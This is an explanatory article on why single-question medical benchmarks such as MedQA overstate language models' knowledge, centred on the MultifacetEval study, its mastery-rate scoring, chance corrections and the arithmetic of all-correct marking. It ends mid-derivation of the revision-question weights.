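# Why single-question benchmarks overstate what language models know

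## What a benchmark score is taken to show

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Developers train it to predict the next word in a huge collection of books, web pages and other writing, adjusting its internal numbers when a prediction is wrong. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on such models. A model picks up many facts in training, but no index lists them, so researchers mostly find out what it knows by asking it questions.

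A benchmark is a standard set of questions with an answer key, so anyone can give different models the same test. Benchmarks of factual knowledge usually contain one question per fact, in one form, most often multiple choice. Developers publish the share of questions their model got right, called its single-form accuracy. Some researchers have begun to ask about each fact in several ways and to credit the model with the fact only if it gets all of them right. Scores then fall, often sharply. It takes some analysis to tell how much of that fall reflects missing knowledge and how much comes from stricter marking or harder questions.

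### MedQA and the multiple-choice format

Much of this work starts from MedQA, a medical benchmark introduced in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020). It contains questions from medical board exams and mock exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The US part has 12,723 questions, 1,273 of them reserved for testing. Each question has one right option and several wrong ones, called distractors. The original exam questions have five options. Jin and colleagues deleted one distractor at random from each US question, so MedQA circulates in four-option and five-option versions.

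A typical US item is a short case history. One describes a 57-year-old man whose right arm and leg have been weak for two months. His forearm muscles have wasted and his leg is stiff. The candidate must choose what is most likely associated with the cause from five options, one of which is a mutation in the gene SOD1. To answer correctly, the candidate must recognise amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease of the nerve cells that control muscles, and recall that SOD1 mutations cause an inherited form of it. Jin and colleagues labelled 100 randomly chosen US questions and found that 98 were case studies like this and two tested a single piece of knowledge. In the mainland Chinese sample, 75 out of 100 did. A wrong answer to a US question may therefore come from misreading the case, even if the model has learned the relevant fact.

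*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) traces multiple choice to a 1914 Kansas reading test designed to measure comprehension efficiently. The US Army tried the format at scale in 1917, and machines later graded the tests. Multiple choice is also convenient for testing language models. A few lines of code can compare the chosen letter with the key, so no expert has to read the answers. Because many of the questions come from human exams, a model's score can be compared with a pass mark or a student average. *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (2024) also attributes the format's popularity to simple, quick assessment.

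Balepur and colleagues found that multiple-choice tasks made up 79% of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, and 71% of the tests in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4, but only 32% of HELM, another well-known suite. Users rarely want help with such tasks. The same researchers estimate that at most 7.2% of requests in a sample of ChatGPT conversations asked the model to evaluate or compare something.

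### Where the scores stand

Models now do extremely well on exam questions in this format. When MedQA appeared, the best system scored 36.7% on the US questions, where guessing would score 25%. *MultifacetEval* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites later scores of 67.6% for Google's Flan-PaLM and 90.2% for GPT-4. In September 2026, Bruce reported a score of 100% for Darwin, a model from the medical AI company OpenEvidence (*OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, 2026).

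MedQA is public, so a model may have seen its questions in training, which makes these numbers harder to interpret. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) cites a check that found that 99.21% of MedQA's test questions shared eight-word sequences with Dolma 1.6, an open collection of training text. Exam writers use many stock phrases, so a match of eight words is weak evidence that the collection contains the question itself, and commercial developers do not necessarily train on the same text. Still, the big models have very likely seen MedQA.

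Models do about as well on newer exams, however. Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026), in *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, gave four models released in 2025 the Japanese licensing exams of 2019 and 2025, 793 questions in all. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 97.2% right, GPT-5 96.3%, Claude Opus 4.1 96.1% and Grok-4 95.6%. The Japanese ministry released the 2025 questions after the training data of all four models ended, and no model did significantly worse on them than on the 2019 questions, so memorised questions cannot explain the scores.

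For the newest large study, Cirkel and colleagues worked with the German exam institute on 7,485 five-option questions from 24 exams. Access to the questions was restricted. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 99.3% correctly on the exam students sit after their second year and 98.4% on the one after their fifth. Students averaged 71% and 75% on the questions without images.

Language models come closer to a perfect score on some medical exams than on others. In *Performance of Large Language Models on the Brazilian National Medical Education Examination* (Marques, 2026), the best system scored 97.0% and GPT-5 scored 94.3%. *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in the Polish State Specialization Examination* reports that five models scored between 79.2% and 93.3% over two sittings of a specialist exam in anaesthesiology.

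### From a right answer to usable knowledge

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were general capabilities. One example is the title of *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), one of the best-known papers in the field, whose tests include MedQA. Liu and colleagues speak of "textbook-level" knowledge and treat 95% accuracy as the threshold for a dependable source in medical education, though they want much more validation before anyone relies on the models for patient care.

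The reasoning behind such readings goes like this:

1. The model gave the right answer.
2. Therefore it knows the fact.
3. Therefore it can use the fact wherever someone needs it.

Inferring from a correct answer that a model knows a fact assumes that the model used the fact to answer. It may instead have guessed, ruled out implausible options, remembered the question, or followed a cue in the wording. Such cues exist. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo, 2026) reports that always picking the longest option scored 34.6% on the 2026 Spanish exams for specialist training. The same study found no clear link between such surface features and the questions that models got right, so the existence of a shortcut is weak evidence that a model took it.

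The step from "it knows the fact" to "it can use the fact" assumes that the model will still be right when the options are removed, when it is asked to check a claim stating the fact, or when a user has the wrong answer and wants it confirmed. Examiners routinely make this assumption about people, and it usually holds. A doctor who picks SOD1 from a list will normally agree a minute later that SOD1 mutations can cause ALS. But it can fail for people too. Balepur and colleagues cite education research in which students solved multiple-choice questions without full understanding, as their free-text answers showed.

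Psychologists call the general problem construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, defines it as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about what the test is meant to measure. In one tradition, which *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) credits to Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, validity depends on the evidence and assumptions that connect a score to a particular interpretation and use. On that view, the same exam can be good evidence about a student but weaker evidence about a model.

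There is some evidence that a model's score doesn't mean what a student's score means. If the scores meant the same thing and models just scored higher, the same questions should be hard for both. García-Hidalgo compared the two on 828 questions and found a correlation of 0.40, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. Part of the mismatch is a ceiling effect, since all 12 model configurations answered the same 80.7% of the questions correctly, which left little to rank. But a simulation in which models were uniformly better than people gave a correlation of 0.63, so the ceiling effect doesn't seem to explain all of the mismatch.

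The German data show the mismatch more concretely. Cirkel and colleagues picked out 128 questions from the earlier exam that at most 30% of students had answered correctly, and GPT-5.4 got 99.2% of them right. They also picked out 93 questions that at least two leading models had missed. GPT-5.4 dropped to 85.0% on this second set, while students scored about 56%, up from 22% on the first. Only 12 questions were in both sets. Experience with human candidates is therefore a poor guide to what else a high-scoring model can do, though these results don't show that models know less than students.

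### One fact, two answers

Zhou and colleagues, who built the first multifaceted test discussed here, took a multiple-choice question from the US medical licensing exam that describes a patient and asks for a symptom of the patient's disease. GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, picked the correct option. The researchers then replaced "Which of the following" with that option to make the question a statement, but when they asked the model whether the statement was true, it answered that it was false.

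A benchmark would have credited the model with this fact if it had used only the multiple-choice version, but not if it had used only the true-false version. Neither result is a marking error. The model may have got lucky the first time, though that is only one of several possible explanations. Chatbots can also give different answers to the same question on different tries, so some of the conflict may be noise.

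Another, less obvious possibility is that the two questions demand different amounts of knowledge. Suppose a model in effect gives the right option a 40% chance of being correct and each of the four others 15%. It will choose the right option because that option has the highest probability. Asked whether that option is true, it will answer no, because 40% is less than half. The model has learned enough about the disease to rank the five options, but not enough to judge the right one true. A single anecdote about an old model cannot show which explanation applies, let alone how common the pattern is.

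### What "the model knows this" can mean

The example is confusing partly because people use "knows" for at least three different things:

- The model answers one particular question about the fact correctly. Single-form accuracy measures this.
- The model answers correctly however someone asks. A doctor or student who relies on the model needs this, because they will not phrase their question the way the exam board did.
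- The information is stored somewhere inside the model, whether or not a given question brings it out.

One right answer can easily overstate how reliably a model would answer the same question in other forms, as GPT-3.5-turbo's did. A wrong answer can also understate what the model has stored, since it may give the fact in response to a different question. So a low score on a demanding test does not by itself prove ignorance, nor does a high score on an easy one prove mastery.

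### Question forms and chance levels

Researchers need several question forms about the same fact, or knowledge point, to test whether a model answers correctly however someone asks. One example of a knowledge point is the link between SOD1 and inherited ALS. The chance level is the accuracy expected from random guessing. Forms with answer options have five.

| Question form | What the model must do | Example | Chance level |
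|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice | Choose the single best option | Which of these five is associated with inherited ALS? | 20% |
| True-false | Judge a statement | SOD1 mutations can cause inherited ALS. True or false? | 50% |
| Multiple-answer | Choose every right option and no wrong one | Which of these five, one or more, are associated with inherited ALS? | 3.2% |
| Revision | Confirm or correct someone's answer to a multiple-choice question | Alice chose SMN1. Is she right, and if not, what is the answer? | 20% |
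| Open | Answer without options | Name a gene whose mutations can cause inherited ALS. | near 0% |

Any of these can also be negated, with the right answer changed to match. For example, a model that knows SOD1 mutations can cause inherited ALS should say that "SOD1 mutations cannot cause inherited ALS" is false.

On a multiple-answer question with five options, a random guess has a one in 31 chance of being right. Each option can be selected or not, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations, or 31 without the empty one. With four options, the chance is one in 15, or 6.7%.

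Revision questions need more care, because a model can do well by agreeing with every answer it is shown. If half of those answers are right, a model that always agrees scores 50%. Zhou and colleagues therefore give cases where the answer shown is right a weight of one fifth, and cases where it is wrong a weight of four fifths. This lowers the score for always agreeing to 20%, the same as for guessing at random among the options.

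Chance levels matter because the same percentage can reflect different amounts of knowledge. A model that knows half of the facts in a test and guesses blindly at the rest would score 60% on five-option questions (50% plus a fifth of the remaining half) and 75% on true-false questions. A common correction subtracts the chance level from the accuracy and divides by one minus the chance level, so that pure guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. An accuracy of 60% then becomes 0.5 on five-option questions and 0.2 on true-false ones.

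## Testing one medical fact with four kinds of question

GPT-3.5-turbo's two conflicting answers come from the first page of a paper on MultifacetEval, a test method that Zhou and colleagues at Tsinghua University presented at the AI conference IJCAI in August 2024. They wanted to explain why models that scored well on medical benchmarks still struggled with real medical problems. They suspected the benchmarks were partly responsible. Developers may have trained their models to handle the one question form that most benchmarks use. A few benchmarks use several forms, but test different facts with each. If a model does well on multiple-choice questions about the heart and badly on true-false statements about the kidneys, nobody can tell whether the form or the subject made the difference.

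Schools test the same material through quizzes, assignments, projects and exams. MultifacetEval applies the same idea to language models by asking different kinds of question about the same fact.

### Four facets and their question forms

Zhou and colleagues chose four abilities that they consider essential in medicine. They call these facets, and pair each with one question form.

| Facet | Question form | What the ability consists of | Where medicine needs it |
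|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Multiple-choice | Weighing several candidates and choosing the most suitable | Diagnosis, recommending drugs |
| Rectification | Revision | Finding an error in a diagnosis or treatment and correcting it | Computer-aided diagnosis |
| Discrimination | Multiple-answer | Recognising medical concepts and telling them apart | Decision support, personalised medicine |
| Verification | True-false | Judging whether a statement is true | Checking health records and laboratory results |

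The test includes multiple-answer questions because a model can't answer them just by comparing options. The number of correct options isn't given, so a model that finds the best one must still judge whether the second best is also correct. A true-false question has no list of options to provide clues.

The researchers devised the revision question themselves. In their example, Alice has answered a question about a 25-year-old man's disease. The model earns credit only if it correctly judges her answer and gives the right final answer.

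A model can sometimes answer a question using a different ability from the one the question is paired with. It can answer a multiple-choice question by judging each option true or false in turn, which is verification. It can answer a revision question by ignoring Alice and working through the options afresh, which is comparison. Zhou and colleagues say only that each form emphasises its facet. So a low score on revision questions doesn't by itself show that a model lacks a distinct ability to correct errors.

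### One fact written out five ways

Levodopa is a common medication for Parkinson's disease, a brain disorder that causes tremor and stiffness. In the four forms and one negated version, questions about this fact could look like this:

- Multiple-choice: Which of these is a common medication for Parkinson's disease: warfarin, levodopa, isoniazid or metformin? (Levodopa.)
- Revision: The same question and options, followed by "Alice's answer: warfarin. Is she right, and if not, what is the correct answer?" (She is wrong; the answer is levodopa.)
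- Multiple-answer: Which of these, one or more, are common medications for Parkinson's disease: levodopa, pramipexole, warfarin or isoniazid? (Levodopa and pramipexole.)
- True-false: Levodopa is a common medication for Parkinson's disease. (True.)
- Negated true-false: Levodopa is not a common medication for Parkinson's disease. (False.)

The two statements follow templates that Zhou, Liu and colleagues later published for the same kind of disease fact in *Reliable and diverse evaluation of LLM medical knowledge mastery* (2024).

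A model could get the multiple-choice question right without having learned anything about levodopa, if it knew that warfarin prevents blood clots, isoniazid treats tuberculosis and metformin treats diabetes. That knowledge doesn't help with the true-false statement. A model that knows about levodopa but not pramipexole will get the multiple-answer question wrong.

### MultiDiseK, built from a table of diseases

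Zhou and colleagues built two sets of questions. The larger one, MultiDiseK, draws on DiseK, a knowledge base of 1,000 common diseases that 20 medical experts spent about three months annotating. For each disease, DiseK lists symptoms, affected body parts, drugs and surgical procedures. According to the group's later paper, DiseK has 24,413 entries, each linking a disease to one attribute.

Templates turn these entries into questions:

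1. For a multiple-choice question, the researchers combine attributes that belong to the disease with attributes that don't, to make four options.
2. They turn each multiple-choice question into two revision questions, one showing the right option as the given answer and the other showing a wrong option picked at random.
3. For a multiple-answer question, they select one to three right attributes and fill up the options with wrong ones.
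4. For a true-false question, they pick an attribute at random, with a 50% chance that it belongs to the disease.
5. They add a negated version of every question and change the right answer to match.

This gives ten questions for each of 3,167 knowledge points. There are fewer than 4,000 points because some diseases have no drug or operation.

A knowledge point here may not be a single fact. The later paper describes a sample of DiseK with one entry for each disease and type of attribute. It has 987 symptoms, 745 affected sites, 836 drugs and 599 procedures, which add up to exactly 3,167. A knowledge point in MultiDiseK therefore seems to be something like "drugs for Parkinson's disease", a heading under which DiseK has nearly eight entries on average. The attribute in a true-false question is chosen at random, so the statement may concern a different drug from the one in the multiple-choice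 question. A model that picks out levodopa but misjudges a statement about pramipexole hasn't contradicted itself, because these are separate facts. Some of the fall in scores on MultiDiseK probably comes from cases like this, which a test that kept to one drug would not count.

### MultiMedQA, rewritten from exam questions

For a comparison with existing benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues also adapted MedQA. They called the result MultiMedQA, which is also the name of a different medical collection from 2022 listed in *LLMEval-Med* (2025). They used search patterns to pick 800 suitable questions from the 1,273 in the US test set, then rewrote them by fixed rules. In this dataset, a knowledge point is the fact that the original exam question tests.

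| | MultiDiseK | MultiMedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge points | 3,167 | 800 |
| Options per question | 4 | 5 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 6,334 | 800 |
| Revision questions | 12,668 | 1,600 |
| Multiple-answer questions | 6,334 | 1,600 |
| True-false questions | 6,334 | 3,200 |
| Questions per knowledge point | 10 | 9 |

The 800 multiple-choice questions come unchanged from MedQA. The researchers turned each one into two revision questions, as in MultiDiseK, and four true-false questions. They made the true-false questions in the same way as the statement that GPT-3.5-turbo judged false, inserting the right option or a wrong one and writing a plain and a negated version of each statement.

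Turning a multiple-choice question into a statement can change how hard it is to answer. Exam questions tend to ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step, and the wrong options only have to be worse than the right one. To judge the statement "the most likely diagnosis is X" without those options, a model has to compare X with every disease that could explain the case.

The multiple-answer questions were the hardest to make. An exam question doesn't state which fact it tests, so the researchers couldn't easily look up more right answers. Instead, they replaced up to three wrong options with synonyms of the right one. For example, if the right answer were "myocardial infarction", "heart attack" might replace a wrong option. The model then has to select both and no others.

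Such a question tests whether a model treats two names for the same thing alike, and whether it can avoid choosing distractors when it doesn't know how many options are right. Unlike the question about levodopa and pramipexole, it doesn't test whether the model knows several facts, because someone who knows the one right answer and the vocabulary can score full marks.

The synonyms also create a clue, because only the right option has them. Two options that mean the same thing must therefore both be right. In an ordinary multiple-choice exam with one right answer, two equivalent options must both be wrong, so a practised candidate crosses them out. A model that had learned this habit would lose marks here for reasons unrelated to medicine. The multiple-answer questions in MultiDiseK avoid this problem because their right options are different attributes of the disease.

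### The mastery formula

For each knowledge point k and each facet i, the model gets a mark fᵢ(k). The mark is 1 if the model answers every question in that facet correctly and 0 if it gets any of them wrong. Multiplying the four marks gives the result for the knowledge point:

r(k) = f₁(k) × f₂(k) × f₃(k) × f₄(k)

A single zero makes the product zero, so r(k) is 1 only if the model gets everything right. The mastery rate p is the average of these results over the set K of all knowledge points:

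p = (1/|K|) × Σ r(k)

Here |K| is the number of knowledge points.

Suppose we test a model on four facts. It answers every question about the first correctly, but fails only the revision questions on the second, only the true-false questions on the third, and only the multiple-answer question on the fourth. It then scores 100% on the multiple-choice form and 75% on each of the other three, but its mastery rate is 25%.

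The rule is also strict within a facet. To earn the rectification mark, a model must both confirm Alice's answer when she is right and correct it when she is wrong. Because the marks are multiplied, adding a facet can lower the mastery rate but never raise it. Some fall therefore comes from the method itself, and the next section calculates how much.

### Models and prompts

Zhou and colleagues tested 13 models. Eight were general-purpose: GPT-3.5-turbo, Google's Gemini-pro, two sizes of Llama2, two of Vicuna, ChatGLM and Bloomz. Five had extra medical training: Pulse, ClinicalCamel, Med42 and two sizes of Meditron. In model names, 7B and 70B mean 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

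These models date from around 2023 and were not the best even then. The researchers left out GPT-4 because it was too expensive to run on so many questions, and Google's medical model Med-PaLM because it was not publicly available. The results below describe this older generation, and a later section covers newer models' performance on reformulated questions. *Evaluating LLMs Across Multi-Cognitive Levels* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, uses a broader design. It tests models at three levels of thinking, based on Bloom's taxonomy, a well-known classification of learning goals.

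Every prompt began with five solved examples. On MultiMedQA, the researchers ran each model in two settings. In the answer-only setting, the examples contained just questions and answers. In the chain-of-thought setting, they also contained written reasoning, which led the model to reason before answering. Each model answered every question five times in this setting, and a majority vote decided its final answer. On MultiDiseK, the researchers used only the answer-only setting because its questions don't require reasoning through a patient's case. A program extracted the answers from the models' replies, and the researchers say this worked in most cases.

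### Accuracy in each form

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the stronger models and one small model. The MultiMedQA figures are from the chain-of-thought setting, and the revision scores are weighted so that a model can't raise its score by always agreeing.

| Test and model | Multiple-choice | Revision | Multiple-answer | True-false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MultiMedQA** | | | | |
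| Chance level | 20.0 | 20.0 | 3.2 | 50.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 60.4 | 50.1 | 22.4 | 62.2 |
| Gemini-pro | 59.4 | 40.2 | 34.5 | 64.2 |
| Med42-70B | 56.9 | 34.3 | 22.6 | 59.1 |
| Llama2-7B | 35.1 | 18.1 | 5.6 | 51.2 |
| **MultiDiseK** | | | | |
| Chance level | 25.0 | 25.0 | 6.7 | 50.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 74.1 | 59.1 | 44.8 | 63.7 |
| Gemini-pro | 81.7 | 72.6 | 55.0 | 77.0 |
| Med42-70B | 72.5 | 57.3 | 37.1 | 64.4 |
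| Llama2-7B | 27.8 | 25.5 | 15.7 | 55.2 |

GPT-3.5-turbo's 60.4% on the original MedQA questions is close to the 60.2% that other researchers had reported for it, so the set-up seems sound.

On those original questions, the three stronger models score within four points of each other, so a conventional benchmark would rank them about equal. The gaps are larger on other forms of question. GPT-3.5-turbo leads Gemini-pro by ten points on revision questions but trails it by twelve on multiple-answer questions. These differences are a reason to test models with more than one form of question, even for readers who distrust the mastery rate.

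The most informative comparison in the table is probably between multiple-choice and revision questions on MultiMedQA. Both forms use the same questions and options, have the same chance level and include no negated versions, so a model unaffected by Alice's answer should score about the same on both. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 10 points lower on revision questions, Gemini-pro 19 and Med42 23. Missing medical facts can't easily explain this, because the models needed the same facts both times. Either seeing Alice's answer made them less accurate, or they had trouble with the two-part reply. The effect depends on the prompt, though. In the answer-only setting, GPT-3.5-turbo did slightly better on revision questions than on multiple-choice ones, 48.6% against 45.5%.

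Results on multiple-answer and true-false questions are harder to compare with multiple choice on MultiMedQA, because half of those questions are negated and none of the multiple-choice questions are. The comparison is fairer on MultiDiseK, where half of the questions in every form are negated. The three stronger models still do best on multiple choice relative to chance.

Zhou and colleagues rank the facets by how many points the best models score above chance, and verification, tested with true-false questions, comes last. But a true-false score can be at most 50 points above chance, while a multiple-answer score can be over 90 points above. On MultiDiseK, Gemini-pro's chance-corrected accuracy is 0.76 for multiple-choice, 0.63 for revision, 0.54 for true-false and 0.52 for multiple-answer questions, so discrimination, the multiple-answer facet, comes last by a small margin. GPT-3.5-turbo's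 weakest form on the same dataset is still true-false, at 0.27. The evidence that models did best on multiple choice is therefore stronger than the evidence that they did worst on any particular form.

Most models scored higher on MultiDiseK than on MultiMedQA, which the researchers attribute to the lack of case histories in MultiDiseK. The two leading models, GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini-pro, had almost the same average on MultiMedQA (48.8% and 49.6%), but Gemini-pro scored much higher on MultiDiseK (71.6% against 60.4%). The researchers suggest that Gemini-pro had learned about more diseases but was no better at applying that knowledge to a patient.

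#### What reasoning first changed

Reasoning before answering helped most of the larger models, but unevenly. Gemini-pro gained 18.4 points on multiple-choice questions and 22.0 on multiple-answer questions, but only 5.0 on true-false and 3.0 on revision questions. Med42 scored lower with reasoning on every kind of question except true-false. ClinicalCamel, a medical model with 70 billion parameters, had the largest change, from 23.9% of the original MedQA questions right in the answer-only setting to 58.2% with reasoning. Because its parameters were the same in both runs, the 23.9%, barely above chance, was a very poor measure of what it knew.

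#### Small models

None of the models with 13 billion parameters or fewer did much better than chance overall. On MultiMedQA, however, several of them did noticeably better than chance on multiple-choice questions but stayed near or below it on revision and true-false questions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that verification and rectification may be higher-level abilities that appear only in larger models.

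Lack of medical knowledge can't fully explain some of the scores. In the answer-only setting, Llama2-7B got 0.1% of the 1,600 multiple-answer questions right, which is one or two questions. Random guessing would have got about 50. A fixed habit of answering could produce such a low score. For instance, selecting all five options every time would score zero, because no question has five right answers. With reasoning, the same model got 5.6% right.

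### How far the mastery rate falls

To see how mastery changes with the number of facets, Zhou and colleagues started with comparison alone, then added verification, rectification and discrimination in turn. They left out the negated questions because the models so rarely got both a question and its negation right that the results would have been hard to see on a chart. A model therefore needed six correct answers instead of nine to master a fact in MultiMedQA, and five instead of ten to master a knowledge point in MultiDiseK. Including the negated questions, as the formula strictly requires, could only have lowered the mastery rates.

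Even so, they fell sharply. The researchers write that GPT-3.5-turbo's mastery rate with all four facets was "around 50%" below its multiple-choice score on MultiMedQA, and 40% below it on MultiDiseK. They don't say whether they mean percentage points or a proportion of the original score, and this makes a big difference. On MultiMedQA, a fall of 50 points from 60.4% leaves about 10%, while a fall by half leaves about 30%. On MultiDiseK, if the model started from about 74%, the two readings leave about 34% and 44%. (The starting point there is approximate, because the 74.1% in the table includes negated questions.)

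The accuracies in the table make percentage points the more likely reading. A model masters a fact only if it gets the plain multiple-answer question right, so its mastery rate can't be higher than its accuracy on those questions. On MultiMedQA, GPT-3.5-turbo averaged 22.4% over plain and negated multiple-answer questions. To master 30% of the facts, it would have needed at least 30% on the plain questions, which would put its accuracy on the negated ones at about 15% or less. It would also have needed to get the other five questions right for most of those facts. That is possible, but a mastery rate near 10% fits these accuracies more easily.

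The argument for MultiDiseK is similar but weaker. A mastery rate of 44% would almost equal the model's multiple-answer accuracy of 44.8%. The model would have had to answer nearly all the other questions correctly about each knowledge point whose multiple-answer question it got right, unless it did much better on plain questions than on negated ones. The best guess is therefore that GPT-3.5-turbo mastered roughly a tenth of the facts in MultiMedQA and a third of the knowledge points in MultiDiseK, though the table doesn't rule out the higher figures.

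Several smaller models scored fairly well on multiple choice, but their mastery rates fell close to zero once the test included three facets. Models that guess often would be expected to show roughly this pattern, since they would have to guess right several times in a row. The larger models kept more of their original score. The researchers also added the facets in other orders and reached the same conclusions. The order can affect only the intermediate steps, because the product of the four marks is the same in any order.

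### How Zhou and colleagues explain the results

Zhou and colleagues offer a different explanation for each form. Models may do best on multiple-choice questions because they have seen more of them in training. Revision questions are harder because the model has to judge an answer and then correct it. Multiple-answer questions require finer distinctions between concepts than multiple-choice questions, which only require picking the most suitable option. True-false questions provide no options to help the model.

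These explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't test them. Testing the first, for example, would require training a model on true-false questions to see whether the gap closed. The explanations are also in some tension with the researchers' conclusion that the models lack a deep, precise and comprehensive mastery of medical knowledge. If revision questions are simply harder, a model could know a fact perfectly well and still do worse on them, so the fall in mastery would partly reflect the difficulty of the task.

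The researchers say this shallow mastery is probably why models score high on benchmarks but do poorly in practice, and that the models were not ready for real medical work. The caution seems reasonable for a model that often contradicted itself about the same patient. The causal claim has less support, because they did not measure how any of the 13 models performed in a clinic and so could not check whether models with higher mastery rates did better there. They also did not give the questions to doctors, whose mastery rate would also be lower than their multiple-choice score, by an unknown amount.

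The researchers draw two lessons for developers: a medical model needs to be large, and its training should cover many kinds of task. The evidence for the first is fairly strong within one family of models. On the multiple-choice questions in MultiDiseK, Llama2 scored 27.8% with 7 billion parameters and 65.6% with 70 billion, and the larger version also did better on the other three kinds of question. The researchers infer the second lesson from their explanation of why multiple choice is easiest, so it is no better supported than that explanation.

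## How much of the fall comes from the scoring

Almost any test-taker, human or machine, would have a lower mastery rate than multiple-choice score, because adding questions can never raise the mastery rate. The rate can be no higher than the share of facts passed in the weakest facet. We therefore can't conclude much from GPT-3.5-turbo's fall until we know how large a fall the scoring alone would cause.

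### The arithmetic of all-correct scoring

Suppose a model passes each of the four facets for 90% of facts. If it fails the same facts in every facet, its mastery rate is also 90%. If it never fails the same fact in more than one facet, it fails 40% of the facts in total and its mastery rate is 60%. If the failures are independent, the rate is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The same four scores are therefore compatible with a fall of anywhere from 0 to 30 points.

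The number of questions also matters. The table shows the share of facts for which a model would answer every question correctly if its mistakes were independent.

| Accuracy on each question | 2 questions | 4 questions | 6 questions | 9 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 74% | 63% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 53% | 39% |
| 80% | 64% | 41% | 26% | 13% |

MultiMedQA has nine questions per fact, or six without the negated versions. With all nine, a model that answers 95% of questions correctly could fail to master over a third of the facts just by making scattered mistakes.

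Facets with more questions per fact are also harder to pass. In the full MultiMedQA, the comparison facet has one question per fact and the verification facet has four. A model with 80% accuracy on both forms and independent mistakes would pass comparison for 80% of facts but verification for only 41%. A model that only guesses is more likely to get a single true-false question right than a five-option question, but it would get four true-false questions right only one time in 16, compared with one in five for the five-option question.

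### What to compare the fall with

A useful comparison is the mastery rate a model would have if its answers in different forms were independent. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MultiMedQA, with one question per form, the expected rate is the product of the four accuracies, 0.604 × 0.501 × 0.224 × 0.622, or 4.2%. Without the negated versions, each fact has two revision and two true-false questions, which lowers the expected rate to 2% at most.

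The actual mastery rate was probably about 10%, or about 30% if Zhou and colleagues meant a proportional fall. If the model's answers had been unrelated, the fall would have been even larger, to 2%. The comparison is rough because the accuracies include negated questions and the mastery rate doesn't, but both figures are well above 2%. The model's right answers therefore seem to cluster on the same facts, as we would expect if it knew some facts better than others.

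The fall can also be compared with the fall from asking a second question in the same form. A model might get 60% of multiple-choice questions right, but get both the original and a reworded version right for only 52% of facts. If it gets both a multiple-choice question and a matching true-false question right for only 40%, then 8 of the 20 points lost would have been lost even without changing the form. The split is approximate because true-false questions have a different chance level. The five repeated answers in the chain-of-thought setting don't provide this control, because the majority vote turned them into one answer. Zhou and colleagues did include such a control in their later work on true-false statements, where simple rewordings lowered the models' scores less than changes to the statement's structure did.

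The third comparison, with human results, shows that people's scores can also fall sharply. For *Multiple–True–False Questions Reveal the Limits of the Multiple–Choice Format*, Couch, Hubbard and Brassil (2018) gave similar groups of introductory biology students the same questions in two formats. One group chose the best of four statements, while the other judged each statement true or false. According to Hildenbrand and Wiley (2025), in *Supporting comprehension*, students were right 67% of the time in the multiple-choice format and 36% in the true-false format. Couch and colleagues concluded that nearly half of the students who chose the right option probably misunderstood something about the others.

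If the 36% counts students who judged all four statements correctly, as the comparison suggests, guessing explains part of the gap. A guesser has a one in four chance of being right on the multiple-choice version but only a one in 16 chance of getting all four judgements right. After correction for chance, the scores are 0.56 and 0.32, still a big difference. Students who misjudged a distractor lacked knowledge that the multiple-choice version didn't require.

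These students and GPT-3.5-turbo answered different questions, so the students' fall can't be subtracted from the model's. A fairer comparison would give people and models the same reformulated items. Zhou and colleagues gave a small sample of such items to four clinicians in 2025, and the clinicians' accuracy fell too.

### Correcting for chance

Chance levels also affect which ability looks weakest. The table shows GPT-3.5-turbo's results on MultiMedQA in the chain-of-thought setting.

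| Facet | Accuracy | Chance level | Points above chance | Chance-corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 60.4% | 20% | 40.4 | 0.50 |
| Rectification | 50.1% | 20% | 30.1 | 0.38 |
| Discrimination | 22.4% | 3.2% | 19.2 | 0.20 |
| Verification | 62.2% | 50% | 12.2 | 0.24 |

Zhou and colleagues ranked the facets in 2024 by points above chance, which puts verification last. Chance-corrected accuracy puts discrimination last instead, though only by a little, as it did for Gemini-pro on MultiDiseK. Zhou and colleagues use chance-corrected accuracy in their 2025 paper.

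The correction requires an accurate chance level, which can depend on how a model guesses. The chance level for true-false questions in MultiMedQA doesn't, because half of the statements are true and a model that always answers "true" scores 50%, the same as one that flips a coin. For multiple-answer questions, the guessing strategy matters more. The 3.2% chance level assumes that a guesser picks any combination of options with equal probability. If questions with one, two, three and four right options are equally common, a guesser who always picks one option scores 5%. With that chance level, the model's corrected score would be 0.18 instead of 0.20, so the ranking would stay the same.

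### Why revision questions need weights

Guessing habits matter much more on revision questions. Suppose a model knows nothing about a question with m options and accepts Alice's answer with probability p. When her answer is right, the model is right with probability p. When her answer is wrong, the model has to reject it and then guess correctly among the other m − 1 options, so it is right with probability (1 − p)/(m − 1).

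With equal weights, always agreeing would score 50% on five-option questions and always disagreeing only 12.5%. To remove this difference, Zhou and colleagues give the cases where Alice is right a weight α and the others a weight 1 − α. The expected score of a guesser is then:

A = αp + (1 − α)(1 − p)/(m − 1)

They want A to stay the same whatever p is. For that, the amount a guesser gains by agreeing more often, α, must equal the amount lost, (1 − α)/(m − 1). Solving α = (1 − α)/(m − 1) gives α = 1/m. Substituting this into the formula gives:

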